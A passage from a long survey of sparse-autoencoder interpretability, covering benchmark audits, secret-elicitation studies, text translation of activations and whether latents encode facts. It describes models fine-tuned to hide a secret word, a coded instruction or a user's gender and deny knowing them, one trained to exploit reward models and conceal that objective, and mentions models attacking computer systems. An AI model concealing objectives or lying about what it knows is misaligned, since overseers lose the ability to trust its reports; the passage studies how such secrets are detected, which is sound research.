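David Chanin, who also led the first-letter study, audited six of the scores in SAEBench. He repeated each test on the same SAE to measure random variation, and tracked the scores during training to see whether they improved. He also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features to check, where possible, whether SAEs with more accurate dictionaries scored higher.

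Two of the scores failed. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents associated with one category, such as a profession, and measures whether this harms a probe for that category more than probes for other categories. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe deliberately trained on biased data, such as data where all the doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the latents for gender. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as the SAEs received more training. Even at the standard setting for spurious correlation removal, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either score, so they are weak evidence that a new SAE separates concepts better.

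The most reliable test was sparse probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, with results that varied by only about 0.2% between repetitions. On the artificial data, SAEs whose latents were closer to the true features also tended to score higher on sparse probing. But a dictionary can support nearly perfect detection of a fact even when its entries are substantially wrong. Almost every SAE could detect a single known feature with over 99% accuracy using 16 latents, while the average similarity between the SAEs' latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

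The audit also compared similar SAEs. Only seven of Chanin's 34 measures reliably distinguished four variants of the Matryoshka design, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. In the older, five-dataset version of sparse probing, two single-latent scores from single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues found a smaller gap, 0.03, between trained and partly random SAEs, but they averaged over three runs, so a smaller difference could be reliable.

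The city test was stable, and its overall score varied by about 0.2%. Chanin could not check it against known features, because it requires a real language model and nobody has a list of a real model's true features. The board-game tests are not part of SAEBench. The audit did not cover the absorption rate, which depends on thresholds that Chanin et al. chose by inspecting examples, so rankings of SAE designs by absorption use a measure that still needs checking. The finding about "short" is unaffected, because the probe and the interventions established it without using the absorption rate.

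## Investigations that used features to find hidden knowledge

An investigator looking for hidden knowledge has no list of right answers to check latents against. To test whether SAEs help, researchers train a model to keep a secret and have someone else look for it. In a 2025 auditing game of this kind, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Later studies use simpler secrets, such as a single word, which are easier to replicate with small models and to score.

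### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each model had its own secret word, such as "moon" or "smile", and gave hints about it without using it. The word never appeared in the training conversations or the prompts, so each model had to infer it from the hints it was trained to give.

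The researchers looked for the word with an SAE by recording the latents' values at layer 32 while the model gave a hint, then picking the latents with the highest average. They compared this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which tokens the model favours there. The table gives the share of the 20 models for which each method found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

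| Method | One candidate per attempt | Five candidates per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | – |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | – |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, after three hints | 70% | – |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | – |
| Logit lens | 35% | 75% |
| SAE | 35% | 55% |

Reading the hints worked best, which is unsurprising because the model's only task is to give good hints. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that this result would hold for a model concealing an objective.

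The SAE figures depend on a step that a real investigator could not take. The researchers identified by hand, beforehand, which latents in the dictionary corresponded to each of the 20 words, then counted an attempt as correct if one of those latents ranked first. An investigator who did not know the word would have to recognise it from the latents' labels. For "dance", the researchers found two strongly related latents and accepted either. Having two did no harm here, because one is enough to suggest the word.

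*Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, a later study by several of the same researchers, gave the SAE's output to a second, smaller language model, the auditor, which had to guess the secret. It covered three kinds of secret:

- a word, as before;
- an instruction written in base64, which the model followed but would not decode for the user;
- the user's gender, which the model had inferred in training and used in its advice but denied knowing.

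The researchers wanted to avoid latents that are active on almost everything, so they ranked each latent by its average value multiplied by log(1/d), where d is the share of ordinary tokens on which it is active. With natural logarithms, a latent with an average value of 2 that is active on 1% of tokens scores 9.2, while one with an average value of 5 that is active on half of tokens scores 3.5. The auditor received either written descriptions of the top latents or the vocabulary tokens closest to their directions.

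The next table shows the results when the user asked about the secret directly, for example "what gender do you have on file for me?" The word and gender figures are percentages of correct guesses, and the instruction figures are similarity scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

| Extra help for the auditor | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 13 | 50 |
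| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Tokens closest to the activation | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| SAE, descriptions of latents | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| SAE, tokens closest to latents | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 7 | 97 | 98 |

Gender is the clearest success for SAEs. Descriptions of latents raised the auditor's accuracy from chance to 87%, well above the logit lens. Accuracy was 85% on ordinary questions, and it fell to 50% when the descriptions came from the original Gemma model, which had no such secret. The signal therefore came from what fine-tuning had added.

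The search was still easy because the auditor knew that the secret was a gender and had only to choose between two. The researchers also took the latents from the user's first-person pronouns, where they expected the model to represent gender. Even with these advantages, the SAE did worse than two methods that need no access to the model's internals.

In the secret-word task, tokens from SAE latents raised the auditor's success from 42% to 85% when users asked for a hint, but the same method scored 3% when users asked for the word itself. According to the researchers, a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations often contain no sign of it.

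They also found that an earlier version of this test had overstated the SAE's performance. Fine-tuning only on conversations about the secret had biased the models' activations towards it, so the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. The 20 models in the first study were trained only on guessing-game conversations, so its SAE figures may be too high as well.

*MechELK* (2026) reports a broader success, identifying latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive. Its method first combines SAE latents with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, and later uses causal probes. The 78.3% figure is for the whole method, so it does not show how much the SAE latents contributed.

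### Finding a secret and ruling one out

A latent for "female" that activates on a user's pronouns suggests that the model has assumed the user is a woman. An investigator can check this without the SAE. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* tests for it with two-option questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender, such as whether their recommended iron intake is about 8 mg a day or above 15 mg. If the model consistently gives the answers for a woman, the conclusion doesn't depend on the latent.

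A claim of this kind doesn't need a unique dictionary. An investigator with a different SAE might start from a latent for pregnancy or for women's clothing and arrive at the same questions. The dictionary doesn't need to be complete either, since one informative latent is enough.

The check is necessary, though, because irrelevant latents can mislead the auditor. In the guessing game, the auditor succeeded 42% of the time without latents. When it was given latents from the original model, which had no secret word, its success rate fell to 19% if it saw descriptions and 9% if it saw tokens.

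It is much harder to use the absence of a latent to show that a model doesn't know something. The dictionary would need a latent for that knowledge, and small dictionaries lack many such latents. The latent would also have to be active whenever the model uses the knowledge, which absorption can prevent. The guessing-game models knew their words throughout, but when they refused to answer a direct question, their activations often didn't represent the word, so even a complete dictionary would not have revealed it. An investigator would have to examine inputs on which the model uses what it knows.

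A failed search is stronger evidence that there is nothing to find when the method has a higher success rate. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a secret word, and can test any guess and discard the wrong ones. If the method finds 85% of secrets, as on requests for hints, a failed search lowers that probability to about 13%. If it finds 3%, as on direct questions, the probability only falls to about 49%.

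These rates come from secrets that researchers planted in a single round of fine-tuning. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* warns that secrets that arise more naturally may be spread more widely through a model's activations, which would make them harder for these methods to find. The SAEs were also trained on the original models, before fine-tuning, which worked because the original Gemma already represented gender and words like "moon". An SAE trained earlier might have no latent for a concept that the model first acquires in later training, so success on "moon" doesn't show how likely an investigator is to find such a concept.

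### Discovery as the main use

In a position paper, Peng and colleagues defend SAEs by distinguishing tasks that start from a named concept from tasks that aim to discover one. Simpler methods beat SAEs at the first kind, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs or making a model more flattering. Peng and colleagues suggest two reasons. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a probe on the original has more to work with. Prompting is also hard to beat for changing a model's output, because developers train models to follow instructions.

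SAEs have done better when the aim is to discover which concepts matter. In one of their main examples, Movva and colleagues looked for properties of news headlines that attract readers. They trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. They treated each description as a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

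Once the researchers have a hypothesis, they no longer need the latent, because they can label the headlines for the concept directly and test whether it predicts engagement. The new labels don't depend on the latent, so they are unaffected if it was active on only half of the relevant headlines. If the same latent were used for concept detection, the headlines it missed would be classified wrongly.

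The paper's other main example is a study by Lindsey and colleagues, using a close relative of SAEs, of how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". A latent for rabbits was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme in advance, and intervention experiments confirmed this. The narrow latent was useful because, if the dictionary had contained only a latent for animals, the researchers could not have told whether the model had planned a particular word. The size of a dictionary therefore affects what researchers can discover, even when they don't treat its entries as the true units.

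Some researchers reply that the most important problems, such as steering, involve concepts that people can already name. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this view, but they see many open questions that involve concepts people cannot yet name, including which undesirable behaviors a model has.

The secret-keeping experiments are a more direct challenge, since the auditor did not know the word or the instruction in advance and simpler methods still found more than the SAEs did. But those methods worked by asking about a secret, which requires the investigator to suspect one already. An investigator can find a relevant latent without having asked the right question, but none of these experiments measured how often that happens.

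Testing hypotheses also can't recover a concept that never became a candidate because it had no latent. It can only remove false candidates. A missed hypothesis matters little in a study of headlines, but in a search for dangerous behavior it may be the one the investigator most needed.

### Translating activations into text

Two prominent groups have moved away from trying to decompose a model completely. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which they could measure progress. The first case study in a talk about that change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being evaluated.

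A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but this has proven difficult. It now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its steps. Models have also attacked real computer systems, and investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was representing when it acted.

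An increasingly common approach is to translate activations into text. Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders to train Claude to describe its own internal activity in readable words. The company says techniques like this make unsafe behavior and dishonest reasoning easier to detect.

Whether translating a model's representations into text avoids the problem of choosing a dictionary depends on what the method translates. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the decoder directions of an SAE. It adds one direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model as the model processes a fixed prompt, and trains the model's later layers to write an explanation of that direction. This is faster than collecting example texts for every latent, but the explanations still depend on the SAE's dictionary. If the dictionary contains a latent for "blue square", the explanation will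 describe blue squares.

Meng and colleagues found that adding several directions at once produces an explanation that combines their meanings. Because the model receives only the sum, a "blue" latent and a "square" latent together can give it exactly the same input as a single "blue square" latent. A reader could not then tell from the explanation whether the dictionary had separate latents or a combined one.

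The accuracy of the generated explanations is also uncertain. In the best setting, they agreed with existing labels for 52% to 81% of latents, depending on the test set. Agreement was highest for the latents that a Matryoshka-style training objective puts first, but a rare hidden fact is more likely to be among the remaining latents.

The existing labels are also limited because a language model wrote them based on the texts that activate each latent most strongly. Training on them teaches the system to report what an observer would conclude from visible text, much like the "human simulator" in the vault example. Meng and colleagues accept that agreement with the labels does not show that an explanation is correct.

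The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how an activation at an intermediate layer influences the model's later output and presents the result as tokens, without using an SAE. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it was better than the original at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The lens's units are the entries in the model's vocabulary, so they don't depend on an SAE's random seed or dictionary size, but the model's concepts may not correspond to single tokens.

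A method that translates a whole activation into sentences is less constrained than an SAE. For example, it could place a day between Tuesday and Thursday, where an SAE with too few latents has to divide the week into blocks. But translation still involves choosing how much detail to give and what to leave out. The toy activation from the first section could become "a question about France" or "a question about a European country". Limiting the length has much the same effect as limiting k, since a short text has room for only a few concepts, which makes words that combine several more useful.

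If the training rewards texts from which another network can rebuild the activation, as the name "autoencoder" implies, many different descriptions may work equally well. Researchers could measure this by training two translators from different seeds and comparing the claims in their texts, just as they have compared SAE latents across seeds.

It is also hard to rule things out from a text description of an activation. The description might omit the user's gender because the activation doesn't encode it, or because the description covered something else instead. With an SAE, an investigator can at least search a finite dictionary for a latent about gender and check whether it was active, whereas a text description comes with no list of what it could have mentioned.

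## The gap between a feature and a fact

Even if an SAE produced a canonical dictionary, with the same entries for every seed and nothing missing, the dictionary would be closer to a vocabulary than to a list of facts. The label "Golden Gate Bridge", for example, only names a thing, whereas the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco" can be true or false because it joins an entity (the bridge), a relation (being in a place) and a value (San Francisco). Philosophers use the word "proposition" for what such a sentence expresses.

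### Concepts, claims in context and stored facts

When a model processes a novel in which an earthquake has destroyed the Golden Gate Bridge, a list of what the model represents might include the concepts active on the text, such as earthquakes and bridges. It might include claims the model treats as true in this context, such as that the bridge has collapsed. Or it might include facts stored in the model's weights, such as that the real bridge is standing, which may have no effect until somebody asks about it.

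Chalmers (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* for propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. Some are active at a given moment, and a neural network would encode these in its activations. Others are inactive but available, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and a network would encode these in its weights. An SAE is trained only on activations, so it can detect a stored fact only on inputs that make the model use it. If none of the training texts make the model use a fact, the SAE's dictionary will probably have no entry for it.

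Other methods look for stored facts more directly. Chalmers discusses a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and it answered "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", which spoiled the answer, and then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Some activations in a middle layer mattered most. The researchers then altered that layer so that the model answered "Rome", and the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower", so it is unclear whether a list of the edited model's facts should include "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome".

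A complete list of stored facts may also be impossible in principle. A system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so it would have infinitely many beliefs. Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, the most significant ones, or those that match a query, but none of these lists would be strictly complete.

### Who is taller?

Claims in context are a more realistic target for an SAE, but a set of active concepts may not determine them. Take the sentence "Anna is taller than Ben", and suppose that the activation at its end is a plain sum of three directions:

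anna + taller + ben

"Ben is taller than Anna" gives the same sum, so the same three latents are active with the same values. No dictionary, however large, could distinguish the two sentences, because an SAE's output depends only on the activation. Wattenberg and Viégas make the same point in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), using a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

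Language models can answer questions about who is taller, so they must distinguish the two cases somewhere. Researchers use the term "binding" for joining an attribute or role to the right entity. Wattenberg and Viégas survey several ways a network might do this, and each would affect an SAE differently.

A model could represent who is taller by transforming each person's direction according to their role. If the matrix A marks the taller person and B the shorter one, the activation contains A·anna + B·ben, which differs from A·ben + B·anna. An SAE trained on such activations would tend to learn two latents for Anna, one for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. The active latents would show who is taller only if their labels recorded the role. The texts that most strongly activate either latent would be about Anna, so a language model writing the labels might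 well call both of them "Anna". With two comparisons, even labels that recorded roles would not be enough. If Anna is taller than Ben and Carla is taller than Dan, the latents would identify Anna and Carla as the taller people without showing which of them is taller than Ben.

A network could instead have a separate direction for each ordered pair of people, so that each fact had its own direction. For 1,000 people, "taller than" alone would need 999,000 directions, and most pairs would be too rare in the training text for an SAE to learn their directions.

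A third possibility is that the model gives related words matching tags. The tags for "Greg" and "nurse" would resemble each other, and those for "Laura" and "physicist" would share a different pattern. A tag has no meaning of its own and could differ in every text, so an SAE may have no recurring pattern to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural, and a real model may combine several of these mechanisms.

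Experiments suggest that active latents don't combine as simply as their labels imply. If they did, "yellow shovel" would activate the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put nouns into the sentence "This is a …" and then added up to five adjectives. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the noun alone were no longer active on the noun after adjectives were added, and this share grew with the number of adjectives.

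In the middle layers of the small model Gemma 3 270M, roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may still have used the information they carry. Absorption is probably not the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce it, showed similar losses. Some losses may be legitimate. For example, a latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between the two words. Even so, someone who expects a "shovel" latent to be active whenever the model represents a shovel could be wrong quite often.

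### What a record of beliefs and goals would need

Chalmers argues that safety depends on propositions and attitudes as well as concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the full proposition would not be enough either, because a model could represent a war as something that has happened, something it is supposing or something it aims to bring about.

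Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a goal, meaning a system that records an AI system's attitudes over time. In a simple example, a chess program's log lists, in order, the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A fuller log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers allows "generalized" attitudes, which a thermostat also has, since it represents the current temperature and has a target.

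Chalmers thinks SAEs could produce a log of active concepts, since nobody has to specify the entries in advance. Beyond that, he finds several shortcomings:

- Latents mostly seem to stand for concepts, and something else would have to show how "Australia" and "hot" combine into "Australia is hot".
- It is not obvious that they encode attitudes such as goals and probabilities.
- Some describe the model's behavior rather than anything it represents. A latent for sycophancy is active when the model flatters someone, but a model can flatter without having the concept of flattery.
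- The labels can be loose. Other bridges also activate the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

Chalmers accepts that some latents, such as one that is active when a piece of code is unsafe, may represent propositions, but he rules out a separate latent for every proposition.

The unsafe-code example also shows how a concept can become a claim when its position supplies the subject. The latent means something like "unsafe", and the claim is about the code on which it is active. The auditor in the secret-keeping experiments inferred "the user is a woman" in the same way, from a "female" latent active on the user's own pronouns. This works for claims that one thing has one property, as long as the investigator knows what the activation is about, but not for claims like "taller than", which relate two things in a particular order.

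### When a representation counts as a belief

Representing a proposition is also different from treating it as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal representation belief-like.

Accuracy means that what researchers read from the representation is mostly true, at least on settled questions where the model should know the answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because true statements often share some other property, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes that detected true statements with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%.

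Coherence means that the readings fit together. If the model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negation as false. There should also be a reading for "A and B", as well as for A and for B. Coherence alone can't identify beliefs either, since readings of "most Westerners believe this" could pass much the same test.

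Uniformity means that one method of reading the representation works across subjects, so researchers can apply it where they don't already know the answers. There is some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. If researchers change the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, the model should start giving worse advice about rain. This condition resembles the definition of knowledge in terms of explanations of a model's predictions.

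With these conditions, Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for an internal tag that marks any claim as true or false, which SAE dictionaries are not designed to list. If a model had such a tag, an SAE might give it a single latent for "true", active on millions of different statements. A fact would then consist of that latent together with whatever represents the statement's content. Splitting could make the tag harder to find, because a larger dictionary might replace the "true" latent with one for true statements about cities and another for true statements about numbers. A model with a uniform representation of truth would then appear to lack one.

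### Reading propositions with probes

Some researchers have tried to read whole propositions directly. In 2021, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* used probes to test propositions about small text worlds, such as the amount and colour of each beaker's contents.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built propositions from parts. Each text gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, which makes six propositions. They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

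The first step finds the concepts with a probe for each of the four domains (names, countries, occupations and foods). Each probe checks every token's activation and outputs one value, such as "Laos", or nothing. The second step uses the matching tags described above to find which concepts belong together. To locate the tags, the researchers first averaged them between the two people, which made the model's answers about who lived where no better than guesses. They then calculated which small changes to the activations of a name and a country would together restore the right answer. Fifty of the activation's 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture this information. The final step assigns each country, occupation and food to the name with the most similar tag.

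The table compares using the probes with asking the model a series of questions. "All correct" is the share of texts for which a method gave exactly the right six propositions. "Overlap" is the number of propositions in both the method's list and the true list, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Text | Probes, all correct | Probes, overlap | Asking, all correct | Asking, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
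| Simple sentences | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, after "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

The last two rows matter most for latent knowledge. When something made the model answer wrongly, probes trained only on the simple sentences still recovered most of what the text had stated.

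As a control, Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 dimensions with random ones to measure how much binding contributes. The probes still found nearly all the concepts in the simple sentences, but the overlap fell from 0.99 to 0.33. Assigning each attribute to one of the two people by tossing a coin would give about 0.36, so with random dimensions the probes did no better than chance at identifying who did what.

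There is also good evidence that the model uses these tags. In texts about three people, swapping the 50-dimensional part between two names made the model swap their countries in its answers. But the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third, and Feng and colleagues think it may be too noisy for more than two people.

The method also does not detect the relation itself. It assigns "lives in" because the value is a country, so it could wrongly report that Alice lives in Laos if the text said she had fled from there. Because the similarity measure is symmetric, the method could link Anna with Ben but could not show who was taller.

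A single activation may not contain everything a model could answer about a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects move between boxes, and trained probes to read the contents of all the boxes from the final token's activation. In Llama 3.1 70B, that activation did not consistently encode the contents of every box. An investigator may therefore have to combine activations from several tokens, and some claims may not be represented in any activation until the model computes them in response to a question.

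### Graphs built from latents

A different approach keeps the SAE's latents and adds links between them. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) does this for a biology textbook, using Gemma Scope SAEs. It first removes latents that are not specific to biology, partly by comparing the textbook with others on history and geology, and then builds two graphs.

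In the first, two latents have a strong link if they tend to be active in the same sentences. If one is active in 40 sentences, the other in 30 and both in 20, then at least one is active in 50, and the strength is 20 divided by 50, or 0.4. Such links come largely from the text. If someone rewrote the book so that every sentence about mitochondria denied that they produce energy, the latents for mitochondria and energy would probably still be active together, and the link would remain.

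The second graph is closer to the model's computation. It uses a transcoder, a sparse network that reads the activation at one layer and predicts what the model will add by the next layer. A link from one latent to another is strong when both are active, a transcoder unit that reads the first latent's direction is also active, and that unit's output points towards the second. This is evidence of a possible pathway, but Winnicki and colleagues did not test whether removing the first latent changes the second. The transcoder is also a learned dictionary, so its units may depend on its size and random seed, as an SAE's latents do.

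Both kinds of link specify a relation, such as "produces", only after an automated step labels them. That step uses sentences from the textbook for the first graph, and both those sentences and hints from the transcoder for the second. A label can therefore be correct according to the textbook even if the model doesn't represent that relation. The graphs did recover the book's chapters and subchapters, but this shows only that they group topics well, not that they express facts. Winnicki and colleagues say that they are not extracting facts from documents, and they leave open whether the graphs reflect the model's reasoning.

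Other maps are less directly based on the model. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) describes GPT-2 latents with graphs of what occurs together in the texts that activate them. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, place latents near each other when GPT-5 mini's explanations of them are similar, so closeness on their map is a property of the explanations.

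### Could a latent stand for a whole claim?

Some latents in the chess SAEs tracked, though imperfectly, statements that can be true or false, such as "There is a white knight on f3". A large enough dictionary for a language model might likewise contain a latent for "the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco", and splitting might produce it. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that some narrow latents, such as one for prepositions in scientific writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, may reflect the way a model combines features.

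A list of facts could need feature composition, even though it counts as a distortion in a list of atomic concepts. Suppose a scene contains a blue square and a red circle. Separate latents for the two colours and two shapes don't show which shape is blue, but a "blue square" latent does. The SAE can learn this distinction only if the model's activations differ between that scene and one with a red square and a blue circle.

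Claim latents would also cover only some claims, because training favours combinations that occur often. A dictionary is more likely to have a latent for the location of a famous bridge than for "Greg is a nurse", which may appear only once in the text the model reads.

To show that a latent stands for the claim about the bridge, researchers would need to separate the claim from its topic. The latent should be active when texts assert the claim in different words and languages. It should be inactive on texts that deny the claim, and on "she left San Francisco to write about the Golden Gate Bridge", which mentions both places without saying where the bridge is. If the latent stands for a stored fact, it should also be active when a question depends on the bridge's location but the text doesn't state it. Changing the latent should then change the model's answers about where the bridge is and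 which airport is closest, but not about its colour. The city-fact test checks some of these conditions.

To show that splitting produces such latents, researchers would have to compare dictionaries of different sizes. The narrow latents that replace "Golden Gate Bridge" would have to differ in what the text claims about the bridge, not in the text's style or subject. For roles, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest a more systematic test. If one matrix turned the "Anna as the taller person" latent into "Anna as the shorter person", and did the same for Ben, Carla and many others, the duplicates would very probably reflect how the model represents the relation.

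## Which differences between dictionaries change the list of facts

Dictionaries of different sizes contain different latents, and so do dictionaries trained from different seeds. This suggests a short argument against the idea that a model has one list of represented facts:

1. A model represents whatever the best explanation of its predictions mentions.
2. The best explanation is a sparse dictionary that reconstructs the model's activations well.
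3. Equally good dictionaries contain different latents.
4. Therefore, there is no unique list of the facts a model represents.

The first step is the Alignment Research Center's proposal for what it means for a model to know something. The seed experiments support the third step better than the size experiments do, because dictionaries of different sizes differ in accuracy. The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps, because two dictionaries with different latents can express the same facts.

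The second step is also doubtful, because an SAE reconstructs activations, while the proposal is about explaining predictions. A dictionary with one latent for every activation would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining anything. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes "ontic" explanations, which describe what is really in a network, from "epistemic" ones, which may be useful rules of thumb for prediction but have little basis in reality. The first step needs an ontic explanation, and a low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary provides one.

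Other kinds of explanation face a similar problem, though. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits, or parts of a network, could reproduce the network's behavior. A single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the network's internal causes and effects.

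If several explanations tie for best, the first step could mean that a model represents whatever appears in any of them, or only what appears in all of them. In the weekday example, the first reading would put both "weekend" and "Monday or Tuesday" on the list, and the second would put neither.

### Vocabulary, coverage and verdict

Whether two dictionaries give different facts depends on how they differ. They can differ in vocabulary, in coverage or in verdict.

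The colour-and-shape example shows a difference in vocabulary. It comes from an essay by Lewis Smith (2024), *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. One-to-one matching would leave at least three of the nine combined latents without a partner among the six separate ones. Yet two kinds of rule translate between the dictionaries:

- "Blue square" is active exactly when "blue" and "square" are both active.
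- "Blue" is active exactly when "blue square", "blue circle" or "blue triangle" is active.

Anyone who knows the rules can read the same facts from either dictionary, so nothing about the model is in dispute.

The rules work only if each input contains a single shape, because separate latents don't show which colour belongs to which shape. The rules also have to be simple, because with a long enough lookup table, even a dictionary with one latent per activation would translate into any other. A translation is good evidence that two dictionaries express the same facts only if it can be stated briefly and still works on new texts.

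Two dictionaries differ in coverage when one lacks information that the other has. For example, the smallest GPT-2 SAE lacks the "make sure" latent found in the next larger one. Its list of facts is shorter but doesn't contradict the larger SAE's list, so combining the two lists would resolve the difference.

A difference in verdict looks more serious, because here both dictionaries have a latent with the same label but only one of those latents is active on a given input. For example, Peng and colleagues' general "a" latent is active on nearly all words beginning with "ab" in the SAE with 512 latents, but on only about a quarter of them in the SAE with 2,048. Given the word "about", someone would probably conclude that the model represents the initial "a" if they used the smaller SAE, but not if they used the larger one.

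The larger SAE has another latent that is active on 87% of words beginning with "ab". In terms of the largest SAE's directions, this latent consists of 0.85 of "ab" and 0.36 of "a", so it adds some of the "a" direction whenever it is active. An investigator who knows that "ab" implies "a" can therefore translate between the two dictionaries for most of these words. The apparent contradiction came from reading an inactive latent as "no", when another latent might carry the same fact. The translation is obvious for spelling, but with a less familiar concept the investigator may not know which latents to check.

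Differences between dictionaries that no translation can remove would be much stronger evidence against a single list. For example, for the same activation, one dictionary's active latents might imply that the user is a woman, and another's that the user is a man. The comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes and seeds measured how similar their latents are, which would not reveal such a conflict.

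For facts that a linear probe can read, the reconstruction error limits how far two dictionaries can conflict. If both SAEs reconstructed an activation perfectly, the probe would give the same answer on both reconstructions. Otherwise, the reconstructions can differ by at most the sum of their errors. The standard TopK SAE on Pythia 160M has a typical error of about 41% of the activation's length, so two such reconstructions could differ by up to 82% of it. That is enough to lose or distort a fact that contributes, say, a fifth of the length. Better reconstruction would reduce the possible difference, but a wrong label could still mislead an investigator who reads labels.

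### What the measured differences mostly are

Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contain novel latents, which capture information that smaller dictionaries miss, so changing a dictionary's size changes which facts it covers. Where a larger dictionary only splits or combines the latents of a smaller one, the two cover the same facts with different latents.

SAEs trained from different seeds probably differ mostly in how they describe the same facts, but the evidence is indirect. Two runs with the same settings usually reconstruct activations about equally well, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs occupy much the same region. However, two SAEs can have the same total error while each misses something the other captures, and the shared region is large enough that such differences could exist within it.

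Paulo and Belrose describe a latent for country names in Supreme Court citations that has no close match in a second SAE. The second SAE may lack this information or spread it over several latents. Stitching, which here means adding the latent to the second SAE, could distinguish the two cases. If the error on these citations fell, the second SAE would have been missing the information, which is a difference in coverage. If the error rose because the SAE now counted the same information twice, the difference would be in vocabulary.

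Tests with known answers suggest that spreading is common. In the chess experiments, combinations of latents scored much higher than single latents did.

It is least clear how often two dictionaries lead to different verdicts on whether a model represents a fact. Researchers have measured absorption mainly with the first letters of words, where the right answers are known from the spelling. There is no comparable figure for facts such as a user's gender or whether a model has recognised a test. Rare latents are also the least likely to recur across runs, so the average difference between dictionaries may not predict how they differ on a rare fact.

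### Atoms, tools or geometric objects

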